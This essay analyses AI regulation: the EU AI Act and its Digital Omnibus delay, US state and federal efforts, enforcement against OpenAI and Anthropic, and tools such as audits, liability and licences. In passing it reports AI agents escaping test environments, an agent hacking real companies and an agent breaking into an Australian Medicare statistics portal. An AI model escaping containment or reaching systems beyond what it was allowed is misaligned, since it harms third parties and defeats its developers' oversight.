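The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million people, though it can't tell American or Chinese laboratories what to build. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, deals with both present harms and catastrophic risks, on different timetables. The European Commission can already fine the developers of the most powerful models, while most duties for software that ranks job applicants or borrowers won't begin until December 2027. The law's history suggests that this order mostly has causes other than a decision to deal with catastrophe first.

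### Rules for uses

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk their uses posed to people. The European Parliament and member governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

The strictest rules are bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High-risk" systems are allowed but subject to legal duties. They include software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores borrowers, decides who gets public benefits or helps police assess evidence. AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk.

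A company that sells a CV-sorting tool will have to examine its training data for bias, document how the tool works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. An employer that uses the tool will have to tell applicants. (In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people mostly followed severely biased advice, so human oversight may be the weakest of these protections.)

### Rules for models

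A general-purpose model can do many tasks, so its developer can't know every use in advance. Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

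Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

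In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code has limited legal force because, as the European Parliamentary Research Service points out, only companies that follow an official technical standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act.

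### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model.

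Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 60% of the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the company would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The company could still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

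The formula is approximate. It leaves out later stages of training, and for the many models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it should count only those parameters. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better training methods let later models reach the same ability with less compute. The Commission can change the threshold as methods improve. Compute does not indicate the risk of most present harms, such as those from biased hiring software.

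### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | Unchanged |
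| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 |
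| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The amended text exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting those duties. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, but companies and regulators will probably argue over which changes are significant.

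Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Until then, a benefits agency with a risk-scoring system like the Dutch one could avoid the new duties, though it would still have to obey data protection law.

### Did Europe put catastrophe first?

The omnibus is the best evidence of which risks the EU put first. Under the original timetable, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and the main high-risk duties would have begun on the same day. The omnibus kept the start date for the Commission's powers but postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months.

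The Act's earliest rules, the eight bans, mostly concern present harms, and they took effect 18 months before the Commission could enforce any rules against model developers. The maximum fine is also higher for breaking a ban than for breaking the rules on systemic risk. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the rules on systemic risk, the limit is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for selling an app that undresses people in photographs, but at most €300 million for neglecting the risk that its model escapes.

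The omnibus itself added the ban on such apps. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), didn't include it. The Parliament and member governments put it in after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't consented, and child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems built to make this material, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the material.

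The dates also make fear of catastrophe an unlikely reason for the delay. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff came later, in July and September. The delay is therefore poor evidence for the distraction hypothesis. The EU acted early on some present harms and postponed protection against others, mainly unfair decisions about individuals.

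### Why did the high-risk duties slip?

The official explanation for the delay is that nobody was ready. Companies were supposed to have technical standards that turned broad duties, such as accuracy, into specific tests. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

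The lack of official standards doesn't fully explain why only the high-risk duties were postponed. General-purpose models had no official standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. It relied instead on the code of practice, which was easier for models because one regulator supervises a few dozen developers. High-risk duties will apply to thousands of companies, with authorities in 27 countries supervising most of them. A voluntary code for hiring software might have helped, but countries would still have had to set up the missing authorities.

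Missing standards could explain why the EU moved the dates, but not why it also narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified paperwork for smaller companies and weakened the duty to teach staff about AI. The other changes fit the second explanation, competitiveness. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, notes that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Negotiations stalled in April 2026 over AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU eventually moved makers of machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

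In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a shorter pause, and only for high-risk systems. Haynes writes that large technology companies also asked for simpler rules and more time. But the Commission and many governments already wanted what the companies were asking for, so it's hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made.

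Pressure from Washington is the weakest of these explanations. President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies, and Vice-President Vance had criticised European regulation at the Paris summit. But the rules for the most powerful models fall mainly on American companies, and the EU kept those on schedule. If it had been trying to please Trump, it would probably have eased OpenAI's main duties rather than postponing the rules for German machine makers. Trade threats may still have made a general loosening of the rules more attractive.

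The delay may not solve the problem of late standards that caused it. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to pass another delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only postponed the problem. She thinks the high-risk duties are too demanding and that the omnibus should have reduced them further. Civil society groups, by contrast, object that the EU retreated from hard-won protections.

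### Who gained power?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has most clearly gained power. It can demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The omnibus also extended the Office's authority over uses, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) called "further centralisation" when the Commission proposed it. If OpenAI built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If another company built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally would. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For the systems it supervises, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records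 and question staff, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. (Most frontier developers do their main work in California, beyond the reach of an inspection.)

The AI Office, which gained power mainly because of concerns about powerful models, will therefore also regulate some present harms. National authorities will continue to oversee AI in policing, border control, the courts, banks and most smaller companies. They can ask the AI Office to investigate a system it supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

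The Office has few staff for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus includes a promise of adequate resources for the Office, but the normal budget process will determine the amount.

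Companies of all sizes that sell high-risk software gained time. The largest model developers gained less. They may deal with one regulator instead of many, but that regulator can now fine them.

People affected by automated decisions lost the most. The Act gives them a right to an explanation when somebody uses a high-risk system to make an important decision about them. The omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk but not the right itself, so a rejected job applicant will probably struggle to use it before December 2027. She can still rely on data protection and discrimination law. People can also complain to the AI Office about the systems it supervises, and a new ban protects victims of faked intimate images.

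### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

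The Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", but its public tone hardened after the summer's hacking incidents. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and monitoring. It had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

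By early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open that month or in January. They would be the first under the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office has in practice started with escaped agents, though the summer's attacks also had actual victims, and the ban on faked intimate images had been in force for only a few days.

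The cases may depend on whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during a test, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may come from a model's development. The Commission could argue that this duty covers tests of models already on sale, or that an agent attacking real companies over the internet is no longer just part of a test. If the EU's courts disagreed, the AI Office could recall a dangerous model from the European market but might have no authority over the tests in which it first escaped.

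## Who decides which AI risks are regulated in the United States?

The European Union addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms in one law. The United States has no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own laws. A few address catastrophic risks, and many more address present harms. Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override these state laws. The outcome will affect which risks American law covers at all, because the main federal proposals of 2026 focus on catastrophic risks.

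### What US states require

| Law | Main duties | Who must comply | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
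| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Much the same companies | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services; up to $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Tell people when software helps to decide on a job, loan or home; explain refusals | Companies that make or use such software | Attorney general | Rewritten in May 2026; due to take effect in January 2027 |
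| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Tell users who could be misled that they are talking to a machine; direct suicidal users to help; remind children to take breaks | Operators of any size | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |

SB 243 gives citizens the most power, because a family can sue without waiting for an official to act. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, though a rejected applicant will get an explanation that might help her sue under existing discrimination law.

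The laws on catastrophic AI risk cover only a few companies and leave them a lot of freedom. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms, although Musk often warns about superintelligence. Illinois went further in 2026 and required outside audits. But developers will pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble.

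### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress first tried to stop these laws by putting a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November, Republican leaders in the House tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", but this attempt also failed.

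On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. He singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to give false answers.

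A president can't repeal a state law. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (lawyers call this preemption), but Congress has to pass the federal law first. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since the order on roughly these grounds. The order could still have an effect, because a state might weaken a law to keep a grant or avoid an expensive lawsuit.

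Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado "the test case". The state's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used in important decisions. Legislators had already postponed the law once before xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which dropped the general duty of care and mainly kept requirements for notices, explanations and a chance to ask for human review. Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but it probably wasn't the only cause, because local companies and the governor had wanted changes since 2024.

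In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI rules on both safety and discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the plan, while legislators in states with leading AI laws criticised it. At that point the administration put competition first and treated rules against either kind of risk mainly as obstacles.

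### The White House begins testing models

That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In early June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before developers release them.

On 12 June the government acted much more forcefully against Fable 5, the public Mythos-class model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that officials improvised it under laws written for other purposes, with no due process for the company.

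After months of opposing safety laws, the administration took Fable 5 off the market. The new powers went to security and trade officials, who had no mandate to examine whether the model discriminated against job applicants or encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Because the government could act without a new law, Congress had no opportunity to set limits.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of the AI model Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill. Fear of a catastrophe therefore helped make the bipartisan draft possible.

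The draft would have required more of developers than any law on catastrophic AI risk then in force. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to examine their precautions every six months. All frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

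The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI safety institute, would run the system. Congresswoman Lori Trahan proposes raising its authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says that state attorneys general could help enforce the rules, but that the federal government could take over a case by filing its own.

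In return, US states would be unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

| State law | Effect of the draft | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, on catastrophic risk | Displaced | Similar federal duties, with licensed auditors |
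| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Displaced | Reports from frontier developers only |
| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-made media | Displaced | Voluntary federal standards |
| Laws on how companies use AI, including most rules on chatbots and hiring | Kept | Not applicable |
| General laws on civil rights, privacy, workers and product liability | Kept | Not applicable |

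Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three catastrophe laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The hardest cases are laws that cover both development and use. Suppose a US state requires a chatbot to show a helpline number when a teenager mentions suicide. That rule governs a product in use, so it would probably survive. If the state requires the developer to train the model not to give instructions for self-harm, a company could argue that the rule regulates development. The second rule may protect teenagers better, because it deals with the problem before anyone uses the chatbot. A company could make the same argument against a requirement to test a hiring model for racial bias before its release.

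Bullock thinks courts would read the clause more broadly than some of its defenders do, though nobody can be sure how much more. Congress has never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption law, so judges would have no firm precedent.

### Why consumer groups and safety groups both objected

Unions and consumer groups feared that US states would lose the power to respond to new harms. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft traded away existing and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return".

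Haworth overstated her case, because the draft would have preserved most existing laws of that kind and offered audits in return. But the audits covered catastrophic risk, so they would do little for a worker rejected by biased software. She was also right to worry about future laws. If legislators discovered that a harm begins in training, they would have to wait up to three years or hope that Congress acted.

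Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws. He argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Three years is also a long time in AI, since GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model three years before the draft.

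Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption of state rules made it harmful on balance. He also found two gaps in the safety rules. If auditors concluded that a company's precautions were inadequate, no one had clear power to make the company improve them. And the draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. He would accept federal rules on catastrophe that replaced only the state rules on catastrophe.

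The draft, a compromise meant to satisfy all sides, also drew objections from the other direction. NetChoice, a technology trade group, worried that audits would expose trade secrets. Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

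### The FRONTIER Act and a proposed ban

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on catastrophic risk separately, as the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors describe it as a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One sponsor, the Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

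The House has not voted on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the time new members take office in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law.

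The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep building and leave much of the checking to private auditors. The ban would transfer much more power from AI companies to the government, because federal officials would decide what anyone may build. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

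While Congress debated, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing law to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

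Before the suit, OpenAI had said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither was written for AI. SB 53 would have been poorly suited to a case about the attack itself, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Obernolte–Trahan draft didn't require actual harm, so in this respect its federal rule would have been stronger than California's.

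The size of the fines would depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. He also wants an order to stop the alleged practices, which could change how OpenAI tests its models regardless of the fine.

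The draft would have left general laws like these in place. So even if Congress removed the states' power to regulate AI development, state attorneys general might still be able to sue over loss of control under ordinary consumer law.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Rijo (2026) concludes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

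On AI, voters were clearest about data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills and local disruption. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved bans or restrictions on them in at least 38 jurisdictions. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

Calling the national result a "mandate" overstates it, because prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran also hurt Republicans. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. He still expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

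That forecast depends on Trump, who can veto any bill. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 senators and 261 of the 435 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a veto. Hashim suggests that Trump might sign a bill he would have rejected a year ago, because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. That is possible, but Trump was still rejecting strong regulation at the Shenzhen summit two weeks after the election.

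The local votes could affect catastrophic risk without any new federal law. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. A county that rejects a data centre because of its electricity use also slows the growth of compute, which many people who fear losing control of AI want. But developers can build elsewhere, including in countries with weaker rules, so blocking data centres locally is an unreliable way to make AI safer.

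### Did catastrophe rules cost people other protections?

A federal government that wants to remove state laws can offer rules on catastrophic AI risks in exchange. The June draft made such an offer. Under it, Californians would have lost their right to see summaries of training data and part of their watermarking law, and future rules on chatbots or bias might also have been blocked. Congress never passed the draft. Colorado's weaker law wasn't part of such an exchange, because nobody received a catastrophe rule in return.

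The evidence so far better supports the opposite possibility, that anger over present harms helps efforts to regulate catastrophic risks. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws on both. Many of its opponents were worried about children, consumers and discrimination, and its defeat left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later. The governor signed SB 243, the chatbot law, two weeks after that. Bonta then used a consumer protection law against a company that had lost control of its agents.

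Concern about present harms has protected state catastrophe laws and helped officials respond to an attack, but it has not yet produced a federal catastrophe law. Officials worried about hacking took the strongest federal action against a frontier model, the order on Fable 5.

The exchange of federal safety rules for preemption of state laws may also return in 2027, because Democrats will probably need Trump's signature and he has wanted preemption since 2025. The wording of the preemption clause will then matter as much as the safety rules. People will lose little if the clause displaces only state laws on catastrophic risk, which the bill replaces with federal rules. But if it again covers all state laws on AI development, some people will lose protections against present harms that no federal rule replaces.

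## Which rules reduce both kinds of harm, and whose power do they increase?

Incident reporting, audits and legal liability can reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe if the law defines harm broadly enough, so a legislature that picks these rules doesn't have to trade one protection for the other. Licences and pauses mainly address catastrophic risks, while bans on particular uses mostly address present harms. The table shows how well each tool works against the two kinds of harm and who tends to gain power from it.

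| Tool | Catastrophic and existential risks | Present harms | Gains between countries | Gains between governments and citizens | Gains between companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful if near misses count | Useful if small harms count together | Countries that hear first | Citizens, if reports become public | Governments |
| Independent audits | Useful where good tests exist | Useful | Countries whose audits others accept | Citizens, if auditors publish | Governments and audit firms |
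| Legal liability | Weak for losses no company could pay | Useful | Countries with large markets | Citizens who can sue | Courts and state lawyers |
| Compute licences | Useful for the largest models | Almost no effect | Countries that control chips | Governments | Governments, and companies that can afford a licence |
| Bans on uses | Useful for a few, such as some weapons | Useful | Countries with large markets | Citizens, if the ban binds officials | Governments |
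| Pause or international cap | Useful if rivals comply | Little effect | Countries already in the lead | Governments | Governments |
| Competition policy, public compute | Less concentration, perhaps more racing | Useful against dependence on a few firms | Countries that build their own compute | Depends on who allocates the compute | Governments and small firms |

The details of a law can reverse any of these results. For example, citizens gain no power from an audit that only a security agency may read.

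### Audits and liability

In an audit, an outsider checks a system against a standard. The same auditor could test a hiring model for racial bias and an AI agent for attempts to leave its test environment, though few people know how to do both.

Audits work badly when companies decide for themselves whether they need one. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law covered only software that played a large enough part in hiring, and employers could judge that themselves, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of those without a published audit were breaking the law.

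It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois will let AI developers pay their own auditors, as in the arrangement that worked worse in Gujarat.

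Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It needs no inspectors, and citizens can start a case themselves. But its effect on safety is hard to predict. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over accidents in planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became about 14% less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. That result probably doesn't apply to a rejected job applicant, who can't make the employer's software safer by being careful. But it is a good reason to hold liable whoever can best prevent the harm, which will sometimes be the employer and sometimes the developer.

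An Australian government review suggested creating a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age. A company would commit it if its model did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be hard when an AI agent acts unexpectedly.

### Licences, bans and pauses

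A licence based on compute would require a company to get approval before using more than a set number of operations to train a model. It would cover the largest models but almost no hiring software.

Medicines are the closest precedent. In the early 1960s an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, while more than 10,000 children in other countries were born with defects after their mothers took it. Congress made approval stricter in 1962. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall the subsequent complaint that a "drug lag" was keeping good treatments from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, though how much of that fall the law caused is still in dispute. Officials get the blame when they approve a dangerous product, but patients who die waiting for a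 good one seldom know that it exists. People who fear extinction might welcome the same caution in an AI regulator, but patients waiting for an AI-designed drug would have less reason to.

Bans on particular uses are simpler and can protect citizens from their own government, but officials can get round them. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other agencies at least five times to run searches for them.

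A pause, whether in one country or under a treaty, would stop companies from training models above a certain size. It would do almost nothing for people whom existing models harm. The most encouraging precedent for an international cap is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Few companies made those chemicals and few make advanced chips, which makes a cap easier to enforce in both cases. But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a company that stopped training frontier models would not.

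### Competition policy and public compute

Competition policy lets a government block mergers, break up companies or make them share something their rivals need. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls it a "critical tool". He fears that a few companies will come to control much of the world's cognitive labour and could then punish a country or firm by cutting off its access. In his worst case, most people end up destitute even though humans are still in charge.

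In 1956 the US government made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents to other firms for free. Markus Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut rivals out. Sharing an AI company's technology might also achieve little if the company still controlled access to customers.

A milder remedy is public compute, where a government gives universities and small companies time on computers they couldn't afford. This makes them less dependent on the technology giants but more dependent on the officials who allocate the time. Neither remedy clearly reduces the risk of losing control of AI, because having more developers could speed up the race to build it.

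### One reporting duty, two cases

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Such duties are still rare. Across the 20 jurisdictions, it found 27 provisions that imposed or recommended some kind of serious incident reporting, and 78 confirmed gaps. Only two of Australia's 45 AI provisions covered incident reporting. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government promised to make reporting compulsory (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026).

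Two Australian cases show how much a rule's effect depends on its wording. In the first, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

The second case began in April 2022, when parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling her benefits for repeatedly missing appointments or other obligations. Nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. By July 2024 it had unlawfully cut off 964 people, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. These people were already living below one estimate of the poverty line.

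#### What counts as serious

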